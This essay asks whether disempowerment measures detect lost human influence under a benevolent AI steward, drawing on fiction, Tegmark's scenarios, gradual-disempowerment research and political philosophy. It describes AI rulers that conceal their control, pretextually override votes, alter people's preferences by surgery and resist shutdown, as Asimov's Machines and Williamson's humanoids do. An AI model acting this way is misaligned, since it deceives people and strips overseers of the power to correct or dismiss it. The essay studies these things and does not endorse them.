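# Benevolent AI stewardship as a test of whether disempowerment measures track human influence or human welfare

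## What is benevolent AI stewardship, and why does it test measures of influence?

Benevolent AI stewardship is a hypothetical arrangement in which an AI system far more capable than people runs a society well. It appears in writing on AI safety and the long-term future, sometimes as a warning and sometimes as a hope. Researchers have also begun to propose ways of measuring how much influence people lose as they hand work and decisions to AI. Benevolent stewardship is a hard case for any such measure because most of the things people usually count would go up even as people lost influence.

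In a hypothetical country of ten million people, an AI system took charge some decades ago. Tuberculosis and most cancers are gone, everyone has a home, and people work as much or as little as they like. The country still holds a general election every four years, with a respectable turnout, and parliament still spends three weeks each spring on the budget. One town council argues for months over whether a new bridge should cross the river north or south of the old mill, and chooses north by a single vote. The bridge is built there because the system picked that site a year earlier. If one councillor had voted the other way, the system would have found the southern soil unsuitable and built in the north anyway. The system determines the outcomes of the budget and the election in the same way.

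*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a paper set around the year 2049, describes similar politics, in which elections continue, representatives ratify what algorithms recommend, and after thirty years only the form of democracy remains. But in that paper, AI infrastructure also absorbs capital, leaving too little for the parts of the economy that serve people. The country with the bridge has similar politics without the economic decline.

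### Steward, influence, welfare, measure

A *steward* is an AI system that holds final power over a society and uses it for the good of the people in it. Its power is final because no person or institution can overrule it when it insists. Stewards could differ in how they decide what is good and in how much they let people decide for themselves.

*Human influence* is the degree to which what people collectively choose or do affects how their society goes. The test is a counterfactual one, based on what would have happened if people had chosen otherwise. In the case of the bridge, the outcome would have been the same. The definition includes what people do as well as what they choose because voting is only a small part of how people steer a society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions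 of people and countless institutions, through culture, markets and competition between ideas. The paper describes control at that scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. People who strike, emigrate, change religion or stop buying something exercise a little of this capacity.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires any measure of power to track how much a person steers outcomes, not how lucky they are. Someone who receives good things no matter what they do is very lucky but steers nothing. The citizens in the example are in roughly that position.

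*Welfare* is how well people's lives go for them, including health, material comfort and satisfaction. It is defined here as separate from influence, because if welfare included influence by definition, nobody could test which of the two an indicator tracks. A broader definition might reasonably include influence, since running one's own affairs may be part of a good life.

A *disempowerment measure* is any indicator or formula used to estimate how much influence people have lost. It could be as simple as the share of national income that goes to wages, or a survey question about whether people feel heard.

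There is some evidence that users' approval is a poor measure of their empowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also examined conversations on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline, so a measure based on approval would have rated them as more empowering than average. This evidence concerns potential harm more than observed harm, and the researchers allow that the ratings might reflect a robust human wish to defer.

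The measure used by Sharma and colleagues also applies to individuals, and it would not settle the case of the steward. They say that people can be empowered in their sense even when the world doesn't go as those people would wish. A whole country could therefore score perfectly even if its citizens had no effect on where it was heading, as long as they saw exactly who ruled them, judged this by their own values, and acted accordingly.

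### Handover as a live proposal

Some people who work on AI regard a future of roughly this kind as one of the better ones available. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer did not much like the idea but preferred it to everyone dying. Under this proposal, usually called "handover", people would live on in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo quotes a version from the writer Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims fit human ones.

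Leaders of AI companies say they do not support the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has consistently opposed it in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz instead complains that the companies know handover is deeply unwanted and have no better plan. The only alternative Mowshowitz can see that would be less bad is not building superintelligent AI.

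The public seems to dislike AI stewardship even when the AI is benevolent. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI developers present as success. 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. It would be a stretch to read these figures as the value people place on influence for its own sake, because some respondents may have doubted that such an AI would stay benevolent. But the answers suggest that many people would not accept rising welfare figures as a full description of what had happened to them.

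### Gradual disempowerment

Much of the current interest in measuring lost influence goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published in January 2025. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involved a sudden loss of control, after one AI leapt ahead in ability or many AIs coordinated. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose influence gradually, as AI systems improve step by step and, without any plan to seize power, become the more competitive choice for one function after another. Their *Position* paper for the machine learning conference ICML lists economic labour, decision making, artistic creation and companionship among these functions. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, but together they produce a society that no longer depends on people to run it.

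Kulveit and colleagues trace disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state. People influence the economy by working, withholding work and choosing what to buy. They influence culture by making things and by taking up or dropping what others have made. States depend on them as voters, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Across all three systems, Kulveit and colleagues count two kinds of loss. Explicit controls such as the vote and consumer choice weaken, and institutions lose a reason to take account of people because they no longer need them to function. On this account, a country could keep all its voting rules while its people lost influence. The losses also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could end in a loss that nobody can in practice reverse, which they class as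 an existential catastrophe.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that people disagree about how seriously to take this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation from disempowerment by whether people can recover their influence. People who delegate a great deal may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as beginning when humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic means of getting it back. The country with the bridge meets that definition if its people cannot dismiss the steward.

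Kulveit and colleagues expect people's welfare to be in danger once institutions can do without them. The stewardship scenario also has people lose influence, but it stipulates that their welfare holds up or improves, and this difference matters for measurement. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes stewardship as an option people could deliberately plan for, but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, especially if they lost control by accident. That may well be true, but an improbable scenario can still be a good test.

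### Why most disasters cannot test a measure

People who work on AI often talk about "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. In either case, people lose their health, their livelihoods and quite possibly their lives, as well as any influence over events.

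Suppose someone proposes life expectancy as a disempowerment measure. It seems a poor choice, since life expectancy has no particular connection with who decides things. But if we test it on a story in which an engineered pandemic kills most of the population and governments fall, life expectancy plunges when people lose their influence, so it correctly indicates disempowerment. Calories per head and the number of trains running would pass the same test.

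A little notation makes the problem exact. Let $W$ stand for welfare, $I$ for human influence, and $M$ for the reading of some proposed measure, where a lower reading is supposed to mean that people have lost influence. Suppose, to keep things simple, that changes in the reading follow

$$\Delta M = a\,\Delta W + b\,\Delta I.$$

We need to know $b$, because a measure with $b=0$ does not respond to influence. In a collapse, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta I$ are both negative, so the reading falls whether the measure tracks only welfare ($a=1$, $b=0$) or only influence ($a=0$, $b=1$). We therefore can't distinguish the two from a collapse. Statisticians have the same problem whenever two variables always move together.

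Under a benevolent steward, human welfare rises ($\Delta W > 0$) while human influence falls ($\Delta I < 0$), so a measure of welfare can be told apart from a measure of influence by the direction it moves. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow for welfare and influence to diverge. They list permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and collapse, and note that it could come "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity".

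The scenario can still mislead in two ways. If a mixed measure has $a=1$ and $b=1$, and welfare rises by 3 while influence falls by 2, the measure rises by 1. It does respond to influence, but the gain in welfare outweighs that response. A measure can also give the right answer about the steward for the wrong reason. Average working hours tend to fall as countries grow richer, so a measure that treats short hours as a sign of lost influence would indicate a loss under the steward, but also in a rich democracy where voters had lost no influence. The remedy is to compare a *matched pair* of imagined societies that are alike in welfare and differ in influence, or the reverse.

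### Four combinations of welfare and influence

Welfare and influence can each be high or low, which gives four kinds of society to draw such pairs from.

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| **High welfare** | A prosperous democracy in which a change of government changes taxes, schools and foreign policy | The country with the bridge, under its steward |
| **Low welfare** | A poor farming district that governs itself and decides how to share out water in a drought | Survivors of a pandemic and a collapse, who struggle to find food and cannot form a government |

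Most public argument about AI compares the prosperous democracy with the survivors. Those two societies differ in both human influence and welfare, so a measure of either will rank them correctly. The prosperous democracy and the steward's country are much harder to tell apart, because their hospitals and incomes could be identical. They differ only in human influence, and a measure that gives both the same score has missed that difference. In a remark from Axios that Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk compared humanity's position after superintelligence to that of "pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador is a fair illustration of the top right of the table, since its veterinary records would show that it is healthy but not that its owner controls its life.

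The farming district tests for the opposite error, counting people as disempowered because they are badly off. Its people are poor and the drought may ruin them, but their decisions determine how the water is used. A measure based on life expectancy would classify them as disempowered and the steward's subjects as empowered.

A measure has *validity* if it responds to the thing its users take it to measure. A valid disempowerment measure therefore changes when human influence changes, and not merely because welfare has changed. Theorists of measurement disagree about what else validity requires, but this standard already raises two questions about the indicators and formulas that researchers now propose. Which of them would register any loss of influence in the country with the bridge? And is a measure that registers none a valid measure of disempowerment?

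## What forms could a caretaker AI take?

Writers have imagined caretaker AIs since at least the 1940s, but few of these AIs resemble the steward that picked the site of the bridge. Some openly restrict what people can do. Others carry out whatever people vote for, and one hides so well that many people doubt it exists. To work out what a disempowerment measure would show in each case, we need to know who decides, what people may still choose, and whether they can undo the arrangement.

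The most detailed versions of a caretaker AI come from fiction. A good story describes the arrangement in enough detail for us to ask what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Stories are not evidence that such an arrangement could work or is likely to come about.

### Ruling people for their own good

*With Folded Hands* (Williamson, 1947) describes small black robots called humanoids that travel from planet to planet and take over the care of everyone they find. One mechanical brain on a distant world controls them. It follows one rule, the Prime Directive, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Their inventor, Sledge, had survived a war that killed almost everything on that world, and he wanted machines that human selfishness could never corrupt.

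The humanoids decide anything that bears on safety, which covers nearly everything. Underhill, a salesman of older and clumsier robots, watches them take over the bank, the police and finally his own house. His wife may not cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They remove her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Only a humanoid can open the windows or work the bath taps. Elsewhere the humanoids have banned scientific research and most active sports. Underhill's daughter is allowed to go on playing the violin, but she gives it up because she will never be as good as her new teachers. A list of what the humanoids prohibit would not include the violin, because no rule stopped her from playing.

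People in this world are safe and live in palaces, but many of them are miserable. Since welfare includes satisfaction, the humanoids' regime doesn't count as a high-welfare society at first. The humanoids solve the unhappiness with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. When Sledge tries to destroy their central brain, they cut out his memory of inventing them and tell him they removed a tumour. He wakes up cheerful and thinks the humanoids are wonderful. On the way home from the hospital, Underhill hurriedly claims to be perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him too. A satisfaction survey would count both men as contented, though only Sledge would be answering sincerely.

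*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. A steward could rule just as openly without making people so unhappy. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.

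The zookeeper doesn't use its power for the good of the people it keeps, so it is not a steward, but it is still useful for testing measures. If people have equally little say under the dictator and the zookeeper, the two societies differ only in welfare. A measure of influence should then give both the same score, so one that shows far more disempowerment in the zoo reflects people's misery.

### Steering people without telling them

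In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), four giant computers called the Machines rule the Earth without appearing to. Each plans the economy of one region. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People still hold all the offices. There is a Congress, and a World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, with a deputy in each region. One deputy admits that the job is largely a sinecure, but another calls the Machine a convenience the region could manage without, and a third insists that it is only a tool. If a researcher asked these last two who was in charge, they would probably say people were.

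Byerley has noticed some small failures. There is too much steel, a canal is two months late, and a mercury mine is producing less than it should. Several of the people responsible belong to a society that opposes the Machines, so Byerley suspects them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, replies that this would achieve nothing. Whenever an executive departs from an instruction, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in which direction that executive tends to stray, then adjusts its next instruction by exactly enough to cancel the disobedience.

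Asimov does not put this into symbols, but it is easy to do. Let $x^*$ be the output the Machine wants from a steelworks, $d$ the amount by which the director exceeds instructions, and $\hat d$ the Machine's forecast of that amount. The Machine asks for $x^* - \hat d$, and the director produces

$$x = (x^* - \hat d) + d = x^* + (d - \hat d).$$

Suppose the Machine's target is 100,000 tonnes of steel and the director always makes 5,000 more than instructed. The Machine instructs the director to make 95,000, and output is 100,000. If the director becomes more defiant and makes 8,000 more than instructed, output rises to 103,000 until the Machine revises its forecast. Once the forecast is correct ($\hat d = d$), the director's attitude to the Machine has no effect on output, and the director can change it only by being unpredictable.

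In the country with the bridge, the steward waits for the council to vote and, if necessary, uses a problem with the soil as a pretext for overruling it. Asimov's Machines instead allow for people's decisions in advance, so they never have to overrule anybody. An observer who counted how often the Machines rejected a human decision would find no cases, and might conclude that people were in control.

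Calvin's theory is that the Machines caused the failures themselves, to move their opponents into positions where those people can do no harm. The owner of an iodine plant loses it to a more efficient competitor and becomes an engineer at the new plant, with less pay and responsibility. The engineer in charge of the canal is blamed for a cave-in and resigns. Nobody suffers more than the Machines think necessary, because they may not harm humanity and must minimize harm to individuals. They also hide what they are doing, because knowing might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Calvin admits all this is a guess. When Byerley asked a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it answered only that the matter admitted of no explanation.

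Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers, because people had always been at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces they did not understand. If Calvin is right, there was no influence to lose and a disempowerment measure would have nothing to detect. But her argument confuses control with influence. People have influence if events would have gone differently had they acted differently, and that influence can be large even when nobody gets what they intended. Nobody controlled the old economy as a whole, and it often produced results nobody wanted, but steelmakers changed its course when they doubled their output, and so did miners when they went on strike. Under the Machines, the same actions might not change the economy's course.

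Tegmark's "protector god" takes concealment further. As Conn summarises it, an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists. These people might not suspect that an AI is influencing events, whereas Asimov's characters know that the Machines exist and that people follow their advice.

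The protector god is the hardest of Tegmark's scenarios for a measure of influence, because the AI deliberately protects people's feeling of being in control, which is one of the things researchers would most naturally ask about in a survey. Many people under the benevolent dictator, who rules openly, would presumably say that they do not feel in control. People under the protector god would say that they do, even if they had no more effect on events than people under the dictator.

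It is less clear how much real influence people would keep. An AI that wanted people to feel effective might find it easiest to let them be effective wherever it didn't mind the result. People could really choose their spouses, the design of a park, and perhaps a tax rate. The AI would need to intervene only when a choice threatened something it cared about, and it could do so through luck, timing or well-placed advice. Two protector gods could therefore give people the same feeling of control but very different amounts of influence.

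Concealment can also change a measure's result for a reason unrelated to steering. The measure that Sharma and colleagues applied to conversations with Claude is based partly on whether people hold false beliefs. A society under an open dictator could pass, while one under a protector god would presumably fail because its people are wrong about who runs things, even though people's votes could count for equally little in both.

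### Carrying out people's wishes

Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a galactic civilisation that humans share with vastly more intelligent AIs called Minds. People there seem to get what they vote for. Banks (1994) explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that anyone may call a ballot on any issue at any time, and that each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone it affects may vote. A supervisory machine usually carries out the decision. On an Orbital, the enormous ring-shaped habitat where most of the Culture's people live, this machine is the Hub, the AI that runs the habitat. Humans take turns in public office, but act more as liaison officers than as an executive.

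Private life is freer than in any existing society. Nothing is compulsory, and manners take the place of laws. People can live for centuries, change sex, or have themselves stored and woken in a more interesting age. Someone who commits murder is offered treatment and followed for life by a drone that makes sure they never kill again. Would-be tyrants mostly end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality.

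It is less clear who decides the big questions in the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says that the Minds govern the worlds where people live. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie on the novel *Excession*, where the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads. Banks seems to have wanted citizens to have more say. In his notes on the Culture, he argues that a planned economy needs ordinary people to take a continual and decisive part in setting its goals, and he describes the Culture's levers of power as very widely distributed and very short.

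A vote that the Minds thought disastrous would settle the matter. The notes come closest to this when they discuss starships, each of which has a Mind that could run it without a crew. Passengers may suggest a detour to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". Banks gives the humans aboard a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", a comparison with pets that he published long before Musk's remark about Labradors. Even a ship that agrees to the detour was free to refuse, so whether the passengers have any influence depends on what would make it refuse.

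A steward might instead try to do what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as an objective for a "Friendly" AI, one that would act well towards humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they had more knowledge, quicker minds and characters closer to the ones they hope for, and had grown up further together. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole, look for the wishes on which people converged, and use the result to set its goals.

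A town might vote to keep drawing water from a shrinking lake, although its people would vote to stop if they understood the geology. A steward that followed their current wishes would keep the pumps running, while one that followed their extrapolated wishes would switch them off and could claim, with some justification, to be doing what they really wanted. But the second steward would treat the vote only as evidence of what hypothetical, better-informed townspeople would choose. If it already knew what they would choose, it would do the same thing whichever way the vote went, so the actual townspeople might have no influence over the lake.

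Nobody knows how to build such a system. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the proposal is extraordinarily difficult to implement, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky also thought his paper on the proposal was obsolete almost as soon as it came out, because it had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a society people would want to live in. A procedure that ran once could conclude that people should govern themselves and then leave them to it, whereas a permanent one would keep people living under its predictions about them.

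### Leaving people alone within limits

Unlike the stewards described so far, which concern themselves with a wide range of matters, Tegmark's "gatekeeper" has the single purpose of preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence. It interferes as little as it can in everything else. In Conn's summary, the gatekeeper's world has human-machine cyborgs and plenty of helper robots a little less intelligent than people, but technological progress has permanently stopped.

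A gatekeeper doesn't quite fit the definition of a steward either, because it would not prevent a famine unless the famine threatened its purpose. A more caring version might guarantee everyone food and medicine, prevent wars, and forbid a few things such as settling other planets. Within those limits, people could run their towns, schools and parliaments, and the vote on the bridge would decide where the bridge went.

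People in such a society would make almost as many decisions as they do now, so a measure that counted decisions would show little change. But the few decisions they lost might affect the future more than all the rest combined. It is unclear how much weight a measure should give to a choice about whether humanity ever leaves the Earth, compared with a million choices about schools.

People can also lose influence to each other, as two more of Tegmark's scenarios show. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state blocks superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. Most of its citizens might have no more say over the ban than if a gatekeeper AI had imposed it. In the "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable wealth and technology, for good or ill. Humanity as a whole may still not be in control. If only a dozen people control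 the AI, everyone else could be as powerless as under an AI that answers to nobody.

### Can people undo the arrangement?

In several of these accounts, people can refuse the caretaker at first but later lose that ability. The humanoids in Williamson's story arrive as a free trial. Underhill's wife accepts one and could still send it away, but by the time Underhill objects, it has cooked an excellent dinner and arranged her hair, and she doesn't want to. A few weeks later she hates the humanoids and begs for a way to get rid of them, but the one at Underhill's elbow says they will serve all men for ever.

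Sledge's case is more instructive because the inventor had planned for this. The humanoids had orders never to touch Sledge or interfere with Sledge's freedom of action, and they obeyed for years. When Sledge tried to amend the Prime Directive, they ignored the exemption because they ranked it below the Directive. They later let Sledge finish building a weapon because they would eventually need its process for generating power, and they had already shielded the central brain against it. The exemption would have seemed to work if anyone had checked it in the early years, but it gave Sledge no power to dismiss the humanoids because it failed once Sledge used it for something important.

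Asimov's Machines also put their own survival first, because their destruction would do humanity more economic harm than anything else. Byerley, the highest official on Earth, supports them. He wants to outlaw the society that opposes them and make executives swear they don't belong to it. Calvin predicts that his plan will fail because the Machines are already dealing with the society more gently. Byerley therefore cannot overrule the Machines, even to protect them.

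Anyone may leave the Culture for another civilisation, though they lose access to its technology, and the branch of the Culture that deals with outsiders watches them so that they don't start with too great an advantage. Larger groups can leave too. Banks describes a war over which ships and habitats voted separately; the minority declared itself neutral, and many in it never rejoined. This is much more freedom than the humanoids allow. But while those who leave may gain control of their own lives, they don't dismiss the Minds, which carry on as before.

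An AI built to follow people's extrapolated wishes would step down if it predicted that they would want it to if they were wiser. It could stay in power even if all its present subjects demanded that it step down. Under the protector god, people would probably never make that demand, because they would first have to discover that an AI ruled them.

### Five kinds of steward

Stories and proposals like these combine several features. The humanoids, for instance, override people's wishes and later alter them, and those two policies could affect a measure very differently. It helps to separate five simpler kinds of steward.

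A *preference-following steward* does what people currently want, though it isn't bound to. The Culture's Hubs fit this description if they carry out votes only because they choose to. A *welfare-directed steward* does what it judges good for people, whether or not they want it. Asimov's Machines are examples, as are the humanoids before they resort to surgery. An AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes also belongs in this group, at least when those wishes conflict with what people want now, although it judges what is good by extrapolating their wishes. A *preference-shaping steward* changes what people want until they want what it provides. The operation on Sledge is a crude example, and years of persuasion might have the same effect. A *limit-setting steward* leaves private and local choices to people but fixes the large-scale course of society, as a more caring gatekeeper would.

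The *revocable steward* is one that people can overrule or dismiss. Strictly speaking, it isn't a steward, because its power is not final. It serves as the comparison case because it may run the hospitals as well as the others while people keep their influence. The "enslaved god" is similar if the public as a whole can give the orders.

| Kind of steward | What it does with people's preferences | Private choices | Can people dismiss it? |
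|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-following | Acts on them as they stand, but could stop | People keep them as long as the steward goes on respecting their wishes | No. It may leave if they ask, but need not |
| Welfare-directed | Overrides them when it judges that something else is better | People keep those it considers harmless | No |
| Preference-shaping | Changes them to fit what it provides | People choose freely, from wants the steward has shaped | No, and few would want to |
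| Limit-setting | Respects them in private and local matters, and ignores them on the large-scale course of society | People keep nearly all of them | No, and they cannot move the limits |
| Revocable | Acts on them within the authority people have given it | People decide which to keep and which to hand over | Yes |

A steward may change from one kind to another. For example, one that follows people's preferences could become welfare-directed the first time they ask for something it thinks is dangerous. Until then, it would look the same as a revocable steward, since both would be doing what people wanted.

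Any of the first four could also operate in secret. If the preference-following steward were hidden, people could credit their own parliament with results the steward had produced. A hidden limit-setter might make every attempt at interstellar travel fail for some plausible technical reason. The public has to know about the revocable steward, because people cannot dismiss something they have never heard of. If only a small committee knew about it and could switch it off, the committee would hold that power, and the public would be no better placed than under the protector god.

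## If everyone is better off, has anything been lost?

The people in the country with the bridge no longer decide where their bridges go, but the bridges are safer, the hospitals are better, and nobody sleeps rough. *Welfarism* is the ethical view that how good a situation is depends only on how well people's lives go in it. A welfarist can accept that human influence has collapsed in this country without regretting it, because on this view influence was only worth having for what it brought.

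### The welfarist case

Welfarists can explain why people care so much about having a say. Voters know things about their own lives that ministers don't. Politicians who can lose an election have a reason not to steal public money. But these are protections against ignorant or dishonest rulers, and the steward is neither, so on the welfarist view people would no longer need them.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends the general principle behind this in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that democracy is legitimate only if it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. One objection is that people are equals and so deserve an equal say. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarises Arneson's reply that people may be equal in some ways, but they differ greatly in political skill and in how much trouble they will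 take to work out what justice requires. On this view, the only reasons to give everyone a say are instrumental. One such reason is that it stops corrupt elites from abusing their power, which would not apply under an incorruptible steward.

The case is stronger because a vote is a power over other people. Suppose the country could take its health service back from the steward, but 2,000 more children would die each year if it did. The adults who voted for this would gain influence, and children would bear most of the harm. Each adult would also gain little, because in a country of ten million, one vote almost never changes a national result, with or without a steward.

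A welfarist can also explain why most people feel uneasy about benevolent AI stewardship. We have long experience of rulers who promised to look after everyone and rarely did, so even when a philosopher stipulates that an AI ruler will keep its promise, we may intuitively doubt it.

One could object that results are not all that count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging democracy by its outcomes from judging it by values inherent in the method. *Democratic Collective Decision Making* takes the second approach, arguing against Arneson that democracy is an intrinsically just procedure. The political theorist Valentini thinks that democracy has at most instrumental value where reasonable people's disagreement about justice is thin, but that justice itself requires democracy where the disagreement is deep.

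Valentini's condition matters for the steward because people would disagree about some of the steward's decisions even if they had more data. Nobody disputes that curing tuberculosis was good, but the steward also has to decide whether parents may leave fortunes to their children and whether a valley should go to farmers or to wolves. A convinced welfarist will say that one answer to each question still makes lives go best, and that the steward is the most likely to find it. But that reply assumes welfarism, which is one of the things people disagree about.

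### Mill and Tocqueville on loss of character

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacks the old saying that a good despot would be the best form of government. He doubts that any human could do the job, but for the sake of argument he grants a ruler who could, "one man of superhuman mental activity". An AI steward fits this description better than a human ruler does.

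Mill argues that very few people will work hard at a question if their conclusions can have no effect. Under a despot, most people's conclusions about public affairs have none, so they stop forming them, and whatever they still know about politics is like the knowledge of tools of someone who has never held one. Mill believes their feelings shrink too, because people come to care about things by acting for them, and someone with nothing to do for their country won't care about it. He thinks the whole population eventually turns its attention to material interests and, once the ruler has provided for those, to private amusements.

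For Mill, the loss is one of character. He argues that a good despot is worse than a bad one in any fairly advanced country, because the good one saps people's energy more. He suggests that the Romans might have rebelled against Tiberius if two generations of mild rule under Augustus had not softened them first. His evidence is mostly sweeping history of this kind, along with remarks about "Oriental" stagnation that deserve no weight now, so the size of the effect is unknown.

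Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Sooner or later, Mill argues, public opinion will turn against something the despot wants. A despot who gives way is really a constitutional king. One who refuses must crush the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it, and will eventually lose. The steward in the country with the bridge can avoid both giving way and crushing the opposition in a way Mill did not foresee, by letting the council vote and then using the soil as an excuse for not carrying out its decision.

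This exposes a limit in the argument from character. Mill thought that the prospect of having an effect keeps minds active, but people can believe they have an effect when they don't. The councillors who argued for months about the old mill were exercising their judgement and public spirit as fully as councillors in a real democracy. Those qualities would weaken only if the councillors found out about the steward. A test of civic knowledge might therefore detect an open steward and miss a hidden one, even though people had equally little influence under both.

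A welfarist can also accept much of what Mill says. *Democratic Collective Decision Making* groups Mill with Arneson, as someone who justifies popular rule solely by its ability to produce morally correct outcomes. If a vigorous character is part of a good life, a good steward will cultivate it, perhaps by leaving people difficult problems to solve. But Mill expected any education that makes people more than machines to lead them to claim control of their own actions, as happened when the Jesuits' pupils became the leaders of French philosophy in the eighteenth century. A steward that educated people well would thus lead them to seek control, and would then have to step down, refuse, or change what they wanted.

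Two decades before Mill, Alexis de Tocqueville described something even closer to the steward in *Democracy in America*. He feared that democratic nations would fall under an absolute but mild power that would degrade people without tormenting them. It would see to their security, their pleasures and their inheritances. It would resemble a parent, but would keep people in "perpetual childhood" instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would rarely force anyone to act, but would cover society with small, complicated rules until even energetic people gave up trying to get past them.

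Tocqueville, like Mill, describes a loss of character, but he gives a different cause. Mill worries about people who have no part in their collective affairs. Tocqueville is inclined to think freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if a people could be sure of having one without the other, because being controlled in minor details breaks the will every day, while obedience in great matters is only rarely required. A limit-setting steward, which fixes the course of society but leaves household matters alone, is therefore fairly mild by Tocqueville's standard and deeply corrupting by Mill's. Williamson's humanoids, which ban sharp knives, are almost exactly what Tocqueville feared.

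Tocqueville also thought that such a power could coexist with elections. People would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. Eventually they would choose badly, because they had lost the habit of running anything themselves. Similarly, people with a revocable steward may keep the legal power to dismiss it long after they have lost the ability to judge whether they should.

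### Living at a kindly master's pleasure

Loss of character takes time and might never happen. Another argument is that people lose their freedom on the first day of the steward's rule, before anyone has changed. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes this argument from the Romans, who considered a slave unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Philosophers call this view republican, after the Roman republic.

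For Pettit, someone interferes with a person by removing one of their options, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker say anything at election time. Nobody interferes, so the worker has latitude, but they lack freedom because they speak by the employer's permission. Pettit is most concerned with power over the *basic liberties*, the choices that are important for a flourishing life in a given society, such as whom to associate with and where to live. By one test, a person has enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere would justify.

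On this account, people lose freedom however the steward behaves. A preference-following steward that has never refused a request still dominates everyone, because it could refuse the next one. Tegmark's protector god dominates even people who have never heard of it. Pettit allows that people may be dominated without knowing it, although the dominating agent must be aware of its own power.

A government also interferes with people, by taxing and punishing them, but in Pettit's view it need not dominate them if they jointly control how it does so. On this view, if a preference-following steward and a revocable one ran two countries identically for a century, only the people in the second country would be free, because only they could make their steward stop.

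Not everyone agrees that the kindly master's slave has less freedom. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, keeps the more common liberal idea that freedom is the absence of interference, and argues that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom but not necessarily its amount. If so, an accurate count of people's options could still miss what was wrong with their position.

### Are people without a steward any freer?

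Thomas Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. If Simpson is right, people don't lose this freedom under a steward, because they never had it.

The argument concerns a slave with three masters. No master can interfere with the slave on his own, but any two can together. In one version, one master wants to attack and the other two kindly refuse, so the slave clearly depends on their refusal. In another version, all three are kind. The only difference is one master's wishes, and Pettit holds that a person's good wishes can never secure someone else's freedom, which only an external check can do. So the three kind masters also dominate the slave.

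But almost everyone is in that slave's position, because their neighbours could join together to attack them. Simpson imagines an Indian village where upper-caste people once lynched Dalits, who were at the bottom of the caste system, for using the communal well. Now all the villagers sincerely reject caste, and a Dalit draws water without fear. Only the villagers' convictions protect him. If they changed their minds, they could attack him together, so by Pettit's rule they dominate him.

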